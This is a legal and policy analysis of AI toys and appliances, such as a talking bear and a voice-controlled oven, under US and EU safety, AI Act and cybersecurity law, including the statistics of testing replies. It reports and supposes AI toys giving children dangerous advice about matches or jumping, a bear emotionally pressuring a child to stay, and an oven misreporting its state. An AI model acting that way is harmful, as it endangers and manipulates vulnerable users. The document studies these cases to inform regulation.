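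Showing that a new model has increased the risk could take a lot of testing. If the old model gives an unsafe answer to 0.5% of test questions and the new one to 1%, an authority would need to ask each model about 4,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A new kind of hazard would be easier to spot, although one bad reply does not prove the old model would never have given it.

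The CPSA's definitions contain no equivalent rule about modifications. To treat the company that changes the model as a manufacturer, a US regulator would have to argue that it "produces" or "assembles" a consumer product. That argument is hard to make about a company that edits a settings file, even though the bear cannot talk without the company's server.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties according to a company's relationship to the AI, so the same company can have one role under toy law and another under the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system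 under their own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity".

The company that rents out the bear's language model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The device brand is the provider of an AI system, because it combines that model with its own instructions, filters and voice and sells the result under its own name. A nursery school that uses the bear in lessons is probably a deployer, but a family playing with it at home is not.

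Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. This duty has applied since August 2025 and does not depend on whether the finished product is dangerous. The documentation helps a toy brand choose a model, but it describes the model in general, so the brand cannot learn from it how the model will behave after an hour of role-play as a toy bear.

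The AI Act adds much heavier duties for high-risk AI systems. Whether the AI in a toy or appliance is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a safety component and what outside assessment the product needs. The high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. From then on, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component with its product under its own name counts as the component's provider, even if another company trained the model.

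The same applies if the manufacturer adds the AI later, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. For example, an oven brand might sell an ordinary connected oven in 2028 and send out an update in 2030 that lets a language model control the heat. If that system is a high-risk safety component, the brand is its provider and must manage its quality, keep its records and correct its faults.

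To carry out those duties, the oven brand needs information that only the model's supplier has. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the brand will get. A July 2026 amendment, published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added AI models by name to the list of things this requirement covers. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

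This would be a large change from the minimal sign-up checks that PIRG found at most providers. Standard online terms could serve as the written agreement, but only if they give the brand what it needs to comply. Terms that let the provider change the model's behaviour without notice would be a poor basis for certifying an oven. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary template contract terms.

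A separate duty applies when a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must supply documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, which a large provider can easily do in its terms. Google's current ban on products for under-18s might not be enough, because it covers many products that are not high-risk and leaves out the many high-risk systems that have nothing to do with children. The requirement for a written agreement has no such exception, so a provider that sells its model to an oven brand for a high-risk use would still need an agreement.

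### Four variations on the bear

In the first variation, the Shenzhen factory makes an unbranded bear with a blank label, and a trading company imports it. In the United States both companies are manufacturers and there is no private labeler. The EU definition is harder to apply because it requires someone to market the bear under a name. The blank label is itself a breach of EU law, and the importer must not sell the bear until someone corrects the label. If the importer adds its own brand, it becomes the manufacturer. Adding its address as the importer, which the law requires anyway, should not have that effect. If the factory sells directly to EU families online, there may be no importer, in which case another company based in the EU has to take responsibility before the bear can go on sale.

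A co-branded box might carry both the toy brand's name and the model provider's logo, as could happen in a partnership like the one between Mattel and OpenAI. Whether the provider is then a private labeler depends partly on who imports the bear into the United States. If the toy brand does, it counts as a manufacturer, and because its brand is on the label, the bear has no private label and the provider is not a private labeler. If an outside trading company imports the bear, neither name on the box belongs to a manufacturer, and both owners could be private labelers. The provider must also have agreed to the use of its name, so a brand that advertises a model without permission cannot make the provider a private labeler.

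In the EU, the manufacturer is the company under whose name the toy is marketed. Small print naming the language model identifies a component, much as a jacket's label might name the company that made the zip. But if the model's provider helped design the toy and its logo is as large as the toy brand's, the two companies appear to be selling the toy together, and an authority could reasonably treat both as manufacturers.

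Some toys, such as Kumma, have let owners choose the model. This does not change the position of the US importer or brand, but it does support the argument that the provider distributes its model to consumers, particularly if a parent opens an account and pays the provider directly. In the EU, a parent who modifies a toy for the family's own use does not become its manufacturer. A brand that offers a menu of models has planned for every choice on it, so it remains responsible when an owner picks one that explains how to light a match. The brand has less control if owners can connect any model they like, but if it publishes instructions for doing so, as FoloToy does, it would have difficulty arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

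In the last case, the model provider sells its own talking bear. If it has the bear built abroad and imports it, US law treats the provider as a manufacturer. If a US factory builds the bear and only the provider's name is on the label, the factory is the manufacturer and the provider is the private labeler. In the EU, the provider is the manufacturer either way. Under the AI Act, it provides both the model and the finished system, and the question of whether a hosted model is a component matters much less.

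| Version of the bear | Manufacturer in the US | Manufacturer in the EU | Provider under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbranded import | Factory and importer | Unclear until a company puts its name on the bear, then that company | Unclear for the system, for the same reason; model provider for the model |
| Co-branded with the model provider | Factory and importer; the model provider may be a private labeler | Toy brand, and possibly the model provider too | Toy brand for the system, possibly with the model provider; model provider for the model |
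| Owner chooses the model | Factory and importer; the brand is a private labeler if it does not import | Toy brand | Toy brand for the system; the chosen model's provider for the model |
| Model provider's own device | Factory, and the model provider if it imports; otherwise the model provider is a private labeler | Model provider | Model provider for both |

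## Whether harmful speech counts as a safety hazard

A manufacturer's safety duties apply only to harms that safety law covers. Safety law clearly covers a burn from an oven, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy bear that frightens a child or explains how to light a match. In the US, the CPSC says it does not regulate what toys say, whereas EU law counts mental health as part of safety but gives authorities little guidance on measuring the risk.

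### The CPSC's position

The CPSC set out its position because three Democratic senators asked for it. On 15 January 2026, Maria Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey wrote to Peter Feldman, the agency's acting chairman and then its only commissioner. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, asked what the CPSC had done to make AI toys safe for young children, how many were in circulation, what independent testing the toys go through before sale, and whether the agency needed more authority from Congress.

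Feldman replied on 13 February (CPSC, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman's Letters*). According to the legal blog Retail & Consumer Products Law, he wrote that the agency has traditionally dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks of physical injury, and that extending its work to psychological harm would exceed the authority Congress gave it.

Three days later he gave toy companies the same message at the Toy Fair trade show. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) told them that the CPSC is "not a content regulator" and excluded both "mental, emotional, or psychological harm" and physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. The CPSC's ordinary powers still apply to AI toys, so it could act against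 a talking bear whose battery catches fire.

Feldman also said that the agency's injury data contained no evidence that AI in toys had hurt any child. The consumer groups' tests did not identify an injured child either. But the data could easily miss such an injury. If a five-year-old burns a hand after a toy bear explains how to use matches, the hospital will probably record a burn from matches and mention the bear only if someone in the family does. The agency may get better at finding such links. Brien Lorenze, then its executive director, told a Senate hearing in June that it was expanding its use of data analytics to see whether AI features contribute to physical harm, according to *Senate Weighs Tech Forward CPSC Nominees as Consumer Safety Challenges Evolve* (2026), from the retailers' association RILA.

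The CPSC's position does not appear to have changed by early December 2026, although its membership has. At the June hearing on Lorenze's nomination as a commissioner, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about products such as "an AI-powered lawn mower or toy", as Arnold & Porter's *Senate Begins Process to Approve Nominations* (2026) records. Lorenze agreed that the CPSC has authority only over physical injuries caused by physical components, according to Covington's *Few Senators, No Fireworks* (2026). He and Karen Sessions have since taken office as commissioners, restoring the agency's quorum, as the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced in September. Feldman was still acting chairman on 28 October, when the CPSC (2026) publicised another of his speeches. He and Lorenze, two of the three commissioners, have both publicly endorsed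 the narrow view.

The position comes from a letter and a speech, not a regulation, so a later majority could abandon it without formally repealing a rule. A court would not have to accept either view, because under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) US judges decide what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency. The CPSC's view of its own powers does not bind injured families either. *Don't Touch That Thermostat* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls that view "a regulatory signal, not a litigation shield".

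### What "injury" means in the CPSA

The first purpose listed in the CPSA is to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury associated with consumer products", according to the copy on the CPSC's website. The statute defines a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 2052*. The definition doesn't include the word "physical", so both of Feldman's exclusions depend on interpretation.

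Excluding psychological harm has reasonable support. "Personal injury" stands between "death" and "illness", which suggests harm to the body. The law's history also supports this reading. In the late 1960s, Congress ordered the study that led to the CPSA because modern technology threatened "the physical security of consumers", a phrase quoted in *Comments of Courtney Griffin, Director of Consumer Product Safety*, written for the Consumer Federation of America. The Federal Hazardous Substances Act, as published by GPO (2015), also covers the bear and defines a toxic substance as one that can cause "personal injury or illness" when someone swallows, inhales or absorbs it. This is weaker evidence, since a definition of poison could hardly refer to anything except bodily harm.

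The word "illness" is difficult for the CPSC because depression and anxiety disorders are illnesses in both medicine and ordinary speech. A toy that caused them in many children would, on a literal reading, create a risk of frequent illness. A court might respond that Congress was thinking of infections and poisoning in 1972. The exclusion is probably right for a child who is upset for an evening, but it is open to challenge if doctors diagnose a disorder.

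An exclusion for physical harm caused by a product's speech is harder to find in the CPSA. A burned hand is a personal injury whether the child touched a hot toy or followed a toy's advice. The Act's stated purpose covers risks "associated with" a product, which is a looser connection than proximate causation by the product's physical characteristics. The Hazardous Substances Act also broadly treats a toy as a mechanical hazard if its design creates an unreasonable risk of injury in one of several listed ways, such as through sharp edges, or "because of any other aspect of the article's design or manufacture". The written instructions and filters behind a talking bear are arguably part of its design. A court could still limit that phrase to hazards resembling those on the list, none of which involves speech.

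### The case for leaving speech alone

Feldman argues that injury has meant physical injury throughout the CPSC's history. Congress has amended the CPSA several times since 1972 and has never added psychological harm. If it had wanted the agency to judge the messages in dolls, games and children's books, it had plenty of opportunities to say so.

Another objection is that the CPSC lacks the expertise to judge speech. Its engineers can measure the force needed to pull off a toy bear's eye. To regulate what the bear says, staff would have to decide what a four-year-old should hear about death, war or God, and families disagree about that. The agency may also be less able to take on new work than before. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts and former employees who fear that the agency is weaker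 than ever. But a staff shortage is a reason to ask Congress for money and does not determine what the statute allows.

Any federal rule on what a toy may say would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it. Whether a language model's replies count as protected speech is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death that was still at an early stage. A rule against toys telling small children how to light matches would be easier to defend than a rule against toys telling frightening stories, because the government could point to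 a specific physical danger.

### The case for treating it as a hazard

The three senators argued that parents probably do not realise what a chatbot in a toy can say, and that manufacturers should have to reduce the risks before selling to young children. They did not interpret the statute. They also cited parents' testimony to a Senate subcommittee about children who died after conversations with AI chatbots. Those deaths did not involve toys, but they raise a problem for the CPSC's distinction between physical and psychological harm, because a suicide is a death and the CPSA's definition lists the risk of death first.

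The CPSC's past practice is less one-sided than Feldman suggests, because the agency already regulates some words. Under its regulation on defects (16 CFR 1115.4), a well-made product can be defective if its instructions could lead to injury or its warnings are inadequate. Nor does a child's own action automatically put an injury outside the agency's authority. Since 1994, the agency has required disposable cigarette lighters to resist operation by children under five. Neither example is exactly like the talking bear, because instructions concern the product they come with and a lighter supplies its own flame, whereas the bear describes matches, which are a separate product.

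The argument about expertise is also weaker for dangerous instructions than for upsetting conversations. CPSC staff include human-factors specialists, who study how people use products and advise on which toys suit which ages. Deciding whether a five-year-old would follow a toy bear's directions for finding matches is close to their usual work and requires no view on religion or politics.

If the CPSC does not act, it is unclear which federal agency would. Feldman told toy companies that "mature frameworks" already exist, and named the CPSA and COPPA. COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, governs only the personal information that companies collect from children. A month after his speech, senators turned to the Federal Trade Commission instead, in the letter that Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published on 12 March. Griffin's comments to the CPSC in August listed AI-enabled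 products among the new threats to consumers' physical security.

Feldman would prefer the toy industry to write its own standards. Industry standards could also bring speech into federal law, because a revision of the toy standard, ASTM F963, becomes mandatory unless the CPSC finds that it does not improve safety. If the standard's committee added a limit on dangerous instructions, the commissioners would have to accept it or explain their refusal. However, Feldman asked for standards "consistent with our statutory construction", which suggests he would not welcome one about content.

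### An upset child, a lit match and a hot oven

The first test case is a toy bear that begs a four-year-old not to leave and tells her that it will cry all night. She sleeps badly for a week. The CPSC would not act, and it has little reason to under the statute, because a week of poor sleep is neither an injury nor a serious illness. If doctors diagnosed anxiety disorders in hundreds of the bear's owners, the literal meaning of "illness" would support a case, but the agency's current policy would still rule one out.

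If the bear tells a child how to light a match and the child is burned, whether the burn falls within the CPSC's remit depends on how Feldman's phrase "physical characteristics or operation" is read. If the phrase covers every kind of operation, it covers talking, and the remaining question is whether the bear's answer was a proximate cause of the burn. A company selling to five-year-olds can foresee that some of them will do what the bear suggests. If "physical" also limits "operation", the burn is outside the CPSC's remit, because the bear only made sounds. Lorenze's reference to physical components and Feldman's remark about content both fit this narrower reading. The brand can probably expect no CPSC action over the match for now, but it should still take advice on reporting the burn, since Feldman reminded companies in the same speech that they have a duty to report harm.

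The oven does not raise this difficulty, because a physical component causes the fire when the model misinterprets a remark and turns on the heat. According to Sidley, Lorenze acknowledged at the hearing that the CPSC should evaluate whether AI features contribute to physical hazards. A language model that controls a heating element can clearly contribute to one.

The oven can also cause harm by speaking. If it tells its owner that pink chicken is safe to eat, words cause the resulting food poisoning, and the CPSC's position seems to exclude that illness just as it excludes the match. A false statement about the oven itself is different because the oven's heat can then cause the damage. For example, if the voice assistant says the oven is off while it is still heating, the owner may leave a towel on it. The false statement also resembles a faulty instruction, which the agency's regulation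 treats as a possible defect.

### How mental health enters EU law

The GPSR allows a product on the market only if it presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use and with "a high level of protection of the health and safety of consumers". The articles do not define health, but the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a regulation's purpose) quote the World Health Organization's definition, which includes mental and social well-being. Under the recitals, safety assessments should also consider the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for children.

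A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but it can help a court decide what an undefined word in an article means. The argument that health includes mental health is therefore much stronger in the EU than under the CPSA. The articles also require anyone assessing a product to consider whether children will use it and, where relevant, its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". An authority could apply both criteria to a talking bear.

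The new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, addresses this more directly. Manufacturers must assess a toy's hazards before selling it, and for digitally connected toys this includes risks to children's mental health "where appropriate". The European Parliament's *Toy safety* presents this as one way manufacturers must account for children's particular vulnerabilities.

Much depends on the words "where appropriate". The maker of a toy car that uses wifi only to update its software has little to assess, but it would be hard to argue that an assessment was inappropriate for a toy bear that stores a child's secrets and generates speech asking her to stay. However, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether an assessment is appropriate, and it records that decision in its own technical file. An authority may not review the file until after someone complains.

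### What applies until 2030

The 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which applies until then, has a general rule that toys must not jeopardise the "safety or health" of users. The rule covers foreseeable use, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children", so it applies fairly well to a toy bear whose advice leads to a burn. The directive is less clear on psychological harm, because it does not define health and requires manufacturers to analyse only chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards.

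The word "health" in the directive's general rule may already include mental health. If the directive covers only bodily harm, the GPSR's basic safety rule covers mental health instead. Either way, a company may not sell a toy bear that poses an unacceptable risk to children's mental health.

Until 2030, a brand can break EU law by selling a psychologically harmful bear, but no rule expressly requires it to check for that harm beforehand. The GPSR's requirement that manufacturers carry out a written risk analysis does not apply to toys, and the directive's list does not mention mental health. A careful brand would check anyway, since it cannot otherwise know that the bear is safe.

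The GPSR probably also covers the oven's advice about chicken, because bad cooking advice is hard to fit under the detailed rules of the Radio Equipment Directive. That directive protects health and safety, but its detailed rules concern matters such as electrical safety and radio signals. Food poisoning is physical harm, so an authority could act against the advice without settling what the law means by mental health.

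### Proving psychological harm

EU law measures a risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. For the bear's answers about matches, an authority can at least estimate each step that leads to a burn. In an invented example, one child in 10 asks the bear about matches in a year, the bear gives a dangerous answer one time in 24, one in five children who get such an answer acts on it, and one in 20 of those is burned. That makes one burn a year for every 24,000 children, or about two a year if 50,000 children own the bear. Each figure could be disputed, but an authority would know what to investigate.

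For psychological harm, the later steps are mostly unknown. The authority first has to decide what counts as harm, such as a diagnosed disorder, lasting sleep problems or a delay in learning to speak. It then needs evidence that the bear makes that outcome more likely. Common Sense Media's tests measured what the toys said but give no figure for how children reacted. The main toy safety standards, ASTM F963 and its European counterpart, EN 71, limit how loud a toy can be but contain no test of what it says.

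Psychologists can measure changes in children's emotions and behaviour with tools such as the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which parents fill in and which has versions for children as young as two. An authority or university could give some families the talking bear and others the same bear with its language model switched off, then compare the children's scores after several months. The study would need about 400 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) at the usual significance level. An ethics committee might reject the study if researchers already suspected serious harm. The brand could also change the model halfway through, so the results might not apply to the current version of the bear.

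Manufacturers may already have useful evidence. In January 2026, the children's group Fairplay (2026) and other signatories asked toy companies to be open about their safety testing and to publish the reports they were sending to the Senate. An EU authority has more leverage than a campaign group because it can demand the technical file and ask why the company considered a mental-health assessment unnecessary.

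The GPSR and the 2009 directive both require authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious risk before the science is certain, provided the risk is more than hypothetical. Transcripts of a toy bear repeatedly pressuring children to stay, together with child psychologists' evidence about the likely effects, would make a plausible case. A case based on advice about where to jump from, which Miko 3 gave Common Sense Media's testers, would be easier because the authority would only have to show a risk of physical injury.

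## Testing and certification before sale

An authority that relies on transcripts of a toy bear's conversations can act only after someone has bought the bear. Testing before sale is meant to find hazards earlier, and both the United States and the EU require toy companies to test and to keep proof. The compulsory safety tests cover features such as the bear's seams, battery and voice volume, but not what it says. A useful test of its conversation would need far more repetitions than a laboratory runs for any physical test.

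### The bear in a US laboratory

A federal regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, requires every toy sold in the United States to meet "all applicable provisions" of *ASTM F963-23* (2023), a standard from the private organisation ASTM International. The standard covers toys for children under 14 and sets different limits for different ages.

US law also requires an outside laboratory accepted by the CPSC to test children's products, meaning those designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger. A seller cannot avoid this testing just by printing a higher age on the box, because the CPSC also considers how the seller advertises the product and whom buyers would expect it to be for. A toy bunny promoted to three-year-olds is therefore unlikely to be exempt just because its Amazon listing gives an age of 16 to 18.

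In the laboratory, technicians handle the bear as roughly as a small child might. They drop it four times from three feet, pull on its eyes with a force of 15 pounds, and check whether anything that comes off is sharp or could choke someone. They also check how the fabric burns, whether the materials contain too much lead, and how easily a child could reach the battery. Because the bear talks, they measure how loud it is. According to ASTM International, the latest revision of F963 updated the rules on battery access, expanding materials, projectiles and sound levels.

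According to the Toy Association's *Statement on AI & Internet Connected Toys*, the US has over 100 standards and tests for the physical safety of toys. These don't cover what a toy says, so a teddy bear that runs on a language model can pass all of them and still tell a child where people keep matches.

If the bear passes, the importer issues a Children's Product Certificate, which lists the applicable rules, the laboratory, and the dates and places of manufacture and testing. Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to file the certificate's data electronically before the goods enter the country. In his Toy Fair speech, Feldman said that electronic filing creates no new testing requirements and that the CPSC was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that falsify reports. Electronic filing and the revocations make a certificate more trustworthy, but only about what the laboratory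 tested.

The brand has to repeat the tests normally at least once a year, and also after any "material change", which means a change in the design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect whether the toy meets the rules that apply to it. A new fabric supplier could count, but a new language model would not, even if it explained how to light a match, because no rule applies to the bear's replies. A new text-to-speech service might require a test if it made the bear's voice louder.

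ASTM has done some work on AI, but not in its toy standard. ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard* describes changes to F3463, a general guide for connected products. Travis Norton, an ASTM member, says a company should assess the safety of a consumer product that uses AI before selling it, and he recommends "ongoing evaluation". The guide also covers software testing and the collection of incident data. The law does not require toy brands to follow the guide.

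ASTM International's *Subcommittee F15.22 on Toy Safety* lists seven proposed revisions to the toy standard, F963, but only by number, so the list doesn't show whether any of them concerns AI.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

EU law gives a toy brand two ways to show that a toy is safe. In self-assessment, the brand tests the toy or pays a laboratory to do so, writes the technical file and applies the CE mark. In an EU-type examination, an independent organisation approved by a member state (a "notified body") examines the design and a sample and issues a certificate.

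A brand may assess a toy itself if it follows harmonised standards for every relevant safety requirement. These are European standards that the Commission has listed as a way of meeting a particular law. The brand must go to a notified body if no such standard exists, if it has followed the standards only in part, if a restriction in the Commission's listing affects the toy, or if the brand thinks the toy needs outside checking. The 2009 directive already works this way, and the European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation keeps the system from August 2030.

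Today the company that sells the bear under its brand would almost certainly assess it without an outside body, using the EN 71 series for toys and a separate standard for electric toys. The directive lists only physical hazards for analysis, and these standards cover them well.

The position in 2030 is less certain. The new regulation allows self-assessment only if the standards cover all relevant requirements "identified in the safety assessment". If the brand's assessment finds that the bear might give dangerous advice or harm a child's mental health, and no harmonised standard covers either risk by then, the brand apparently has to use a notified body. The brand could object that an introductory recital mentions only the "particular" safety requirements, such as those on flammability and chemicals. But the article itself has no such limit and should prevail over the recital.

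Brands have an incentive not to look hard for conversational risks, because a brand that decides there are none can certify its own toy instead of paying for an outside examination.

Standards work has not yet closed the gap. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025), European standards bodies were still working in November 2025 from a Commission request made under the 2009 directive. The Toy Association's *Two Revised EN71 Standards Published as Europe Transitions to Toy Safety Regulation* reports that one of the 2026 revisions covered inflatables, swings and slides. The association's Jos Huxley expects further updates before the 2030 deadline. Toy standards committees may leave conversation to others, because the new regulation deliberately sets no specific requirements for AI hazards and refers companies to the AI Act instead.

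If a notified body certifies the toy, it must review the certificate at least every five years, and sooner if necessary, in particular if the toy's components change. The regulation does not specify whether a hosted language model is a component. If it is, a brand given three months' notice of a model's retirement may need a review within that time. Even if it is not, the brand must update its safety assessment whenever relevant new information becomes available, and replacing the model is surely relevant.

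From 2030, a digital product passport will replace the paper declaration in which a brand states that its toy complies (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Buyers will reach it through a code on the toy, such as a QR code. The brand must keep the passport accurate, and the passport must remain available for ten years even if the brand goes bankrupt. Customs computers will check that the toy's registration number and commodity code match a central registry. This check will catch toys that have no passport, but a match does not prove that a toy is safe.

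Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* notes that there is no deadline for selling toys lawfully placed on the market before 1 August 2030. A shop could therefore sell a toy bear in 2032 that never had a mental-health assessment.

### Fewer compulsory checks for the oven

The CPSC has no mandatory safety standard for electric ovens, so the oven needs neither a Children's Product Certificate nor tests by a CPSC-accepted laboratory. Its brand would normally pay for certification anyway, because retailers and local electrical codes often require a recognised certification mark. The usual US standard is UL 858, which covers household electric ranges. The wifi radio does need federal authorisation, but that concerns interference and exposure to radio waves.

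In the EU, an electric oven without wifi falls under the Low Voltage Directive. Adding wifi moves it to the Radio Equipment Directive, which has the same electrical safety objectives. The brand can assess electrical safety itself under either law.

Most brands would use EN 60335, the European standard for household appliances, which has rules for "remote operation". The term includes control by sound if someone can give the command out of sight of the appliance, for example by shouting from the next room. The user must first switch the appliance to remote mode by hand, and its own controls must take priority over remote commands. Unless the appliance stops by itself or can safely run continuously, the user must also set the running time before it starts.

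These rules work whatever the language model does. Unless the owner enables remote mode, the model cannot turn on the heat by misreading a remark. Once remote mode is enabled, the protection is weaker, and safety depends more on the thermostat and timer.

### When the AI Act makes a toy high-risk

The AI Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. The AI in a toy is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the toy or the toy itself, and if toy law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

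Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a toy would meet the second condition whether the brand assesses it alone or an outside body does, although the condition seems to exclude toys that a brand can assess alone. Toy law lets a brand assess a toy itself only if the brand follows harmonised standards, and the Commission considers that restriction equivalent to outside scrutiny. A recital in the Toy Safety Regulation supports this reading, but the guidelines are a draft from May and do not bind the courts.

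Most toys that avoid the high-risk classification will do so because their AI is not a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, treats a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. AI used only for convenience or to assist the user does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. The Commission's example of a toy that is not high-risk is one that recommends music.

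The bear is a harder case, but its AI is probably a safety component. The brand would argue that conversation is entertainment and that a bad answer is merely unsuitable. However, the draft guidelines count incorrect outputs and drift as failures, and serious psychological trauma as harm. The danger must also be more than theoretical, and PIRG's transcripts of real toys giving directions for lighting matches meet that requirement. The brand's best remaining argument is that accurate instructions for lighting a match are not a malfunction, which is unconvincing for a product meant to talk safely to five-year-olds.

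The bear's guardrails can also lead to the same result. If the brand advertises that the bear's AI filter protects children from dangerous advice, the filter's stated purpose is to reduce a risk to their safety. The filter then fits the definition, and there is no need to argue about what counts as a malfunction. This reasoning would not apply to a rival that sells the same bear without a filter, although that bear would be more dangerous.

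An AI system can also be high-risk because it is itself the regulated product. The bear's software alone is unlikely to be high-risk on this ground, because the 2009 directive does not count leisure software, such as computer games, as toys.

The oven's model can easily meet the first condition, that it is a safety component, but not the second, that the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission expects most smart appliances to fall outside the definition of a safety component, but makes an exception for AI whose failure could cause a fire. A model that can turn on a heating element fits that exception unless other safeguards remove the danger. The model is still not high-risk, because the brand can assess the oven's electrical safety itself, even without following harmonised standards. The July amendment also disregards outside assessments required only for reasons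 unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. If the same model controlled a gas oven, it would probably be high-risk, because EU law requires a notified body to examine gas appliances.

Even if the bear were high-risk, its brand could assess it without a notified body, provided the brand followed harmonised standards for toy safety and for all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the AI standards were delayed.

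A toy bear that infers a child's emotions from the sound of her voice falls within a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

The amendment also protects existing products. If a brand lawfully sells one bear before the August 2028 date, it can keep selling identical bears afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it makes a significant change to the AI system's design. A brand that rents its model may not keep this exemption for long. When the provider retires the model, the brand has to replace the most important part of the system, and an authority could well consider that a significant change.

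### Cybersecurity and the rented model

Since August 2025 the Radio Equipment Directive has required internet-connected devices to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data. Devices that handle money must also guard against fraud. The harmonised standards for these duties, the EN 18031 series, have restrictions. For example, a toy brand cannot rely fully on the privacy standard unless parents can control access to the toy. If a restriction applies, the brand needs a notified body, which is an independent assessor. The toy may therefore need an outside examination of how it stores what a child tells it, but nobody has to examine its replies.

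The Cyber Resilience Act will extend these duties over a product's life. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for most of them, but companies have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours, for example when an intruder takes over a brand's server and speaks through its toys.

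The EU Cyber Resilience Act classes internet-connected toys that speak or film as "important" products. Their makers need a third-party assessment unless they apply suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or a cybersecurity certification scheme. According to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a product's category depends on its core function, which for an oven is cooking, even if it also has a voice assistant. The oven's brand can therefore assess it without a third party.

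The EU Cyber Resilience Act treats a product's "remote data processing" as part of the product. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), processing qualifies if it happens at a distance, the manufacturer designed and developed it or took responsibility for its development, and the product would lose one of its functions without it.

The server that the brand programs to run the bear meets the whole test, but a language model rented through an API meets only part of it. The bear cannot talk without the model, but the provider developed the model for thousands of customers and not under the brand's responsibility, so it is probably outside the product. In guidance published in July 2026, the Commission separates such outside services from remote data processing, as Thomas Murray explains, and expects the manufacturer to exercise due diligence over third-party components. If the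 brand hired a contractor to train a model specially for the bear, that model would probably count as part of the product.

The brand must therefore secure its own server and choose its supplier carefully, but it does not have to certify the supplier's data centre. These rules do not address the ordinary failures that PIRG found because, unlike a stranger who rewrites the bear's instructions, a child who asks about matches and gets an answer has not breached its security.

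### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose a laboratory did test the bear's replies and found no dangerous answers in n independent exchanges. It could then be 95% confident that the probability p of a dangerous answer in each exchange is below about 3/n. The chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

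The next table applies this formula, assuming that one exchange takes ten seconds and that families own 50,000 bears that each handle 20 exchanges a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean exchanges needed | Time with one bear | Dangerous replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 35 days | 10 |
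| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 347 days | 1 |

Physical tests need far fewer repetitions than tests of a toy's answers because their results generalise. If a toy bear's eye survives a pull of 15 pounds, it will survive a gentler one, and the next bear from the same production line has the same stitching. A safe answer to "Where are the matches?" is much weaker evidence that the toy will also answer "How does Daddy light the candles?" safely.

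A brand can run three million exchanges by sending questions straight to its server, thousands at a time, without using a bear. Judging the answers is harder. At five seconds each, one person would need about two working years to read them, so the brand would probably use another language model to judge them. If that model missed one dangerous answer in ten, the brand would need about 3.3 million clean results instead of three million.

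Targeted testing can greatly reduce the number of test exchanges needed. If only one exchange in 1,000 touches a dangerous subject and all the others are harmless, 3,000 clean answers on dangerous subjects are enough to rule out an overall failure rate of one in a million. This assumes that the tester knows which exchanges are dangerous, which is hard to know in advance because a conversation can start on a seemingly harmless subject, as Kumma's worst one did with Peppa Pig.

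The formula also assumes that the brand reports every test. A bear whose true failure rate equals the limit still has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If the brand runs the whole test 14 times, it has a better than even chance of at least one clean run. A certificate based on that run alone would not be good evidence that the bear's failure rate is below the limit.

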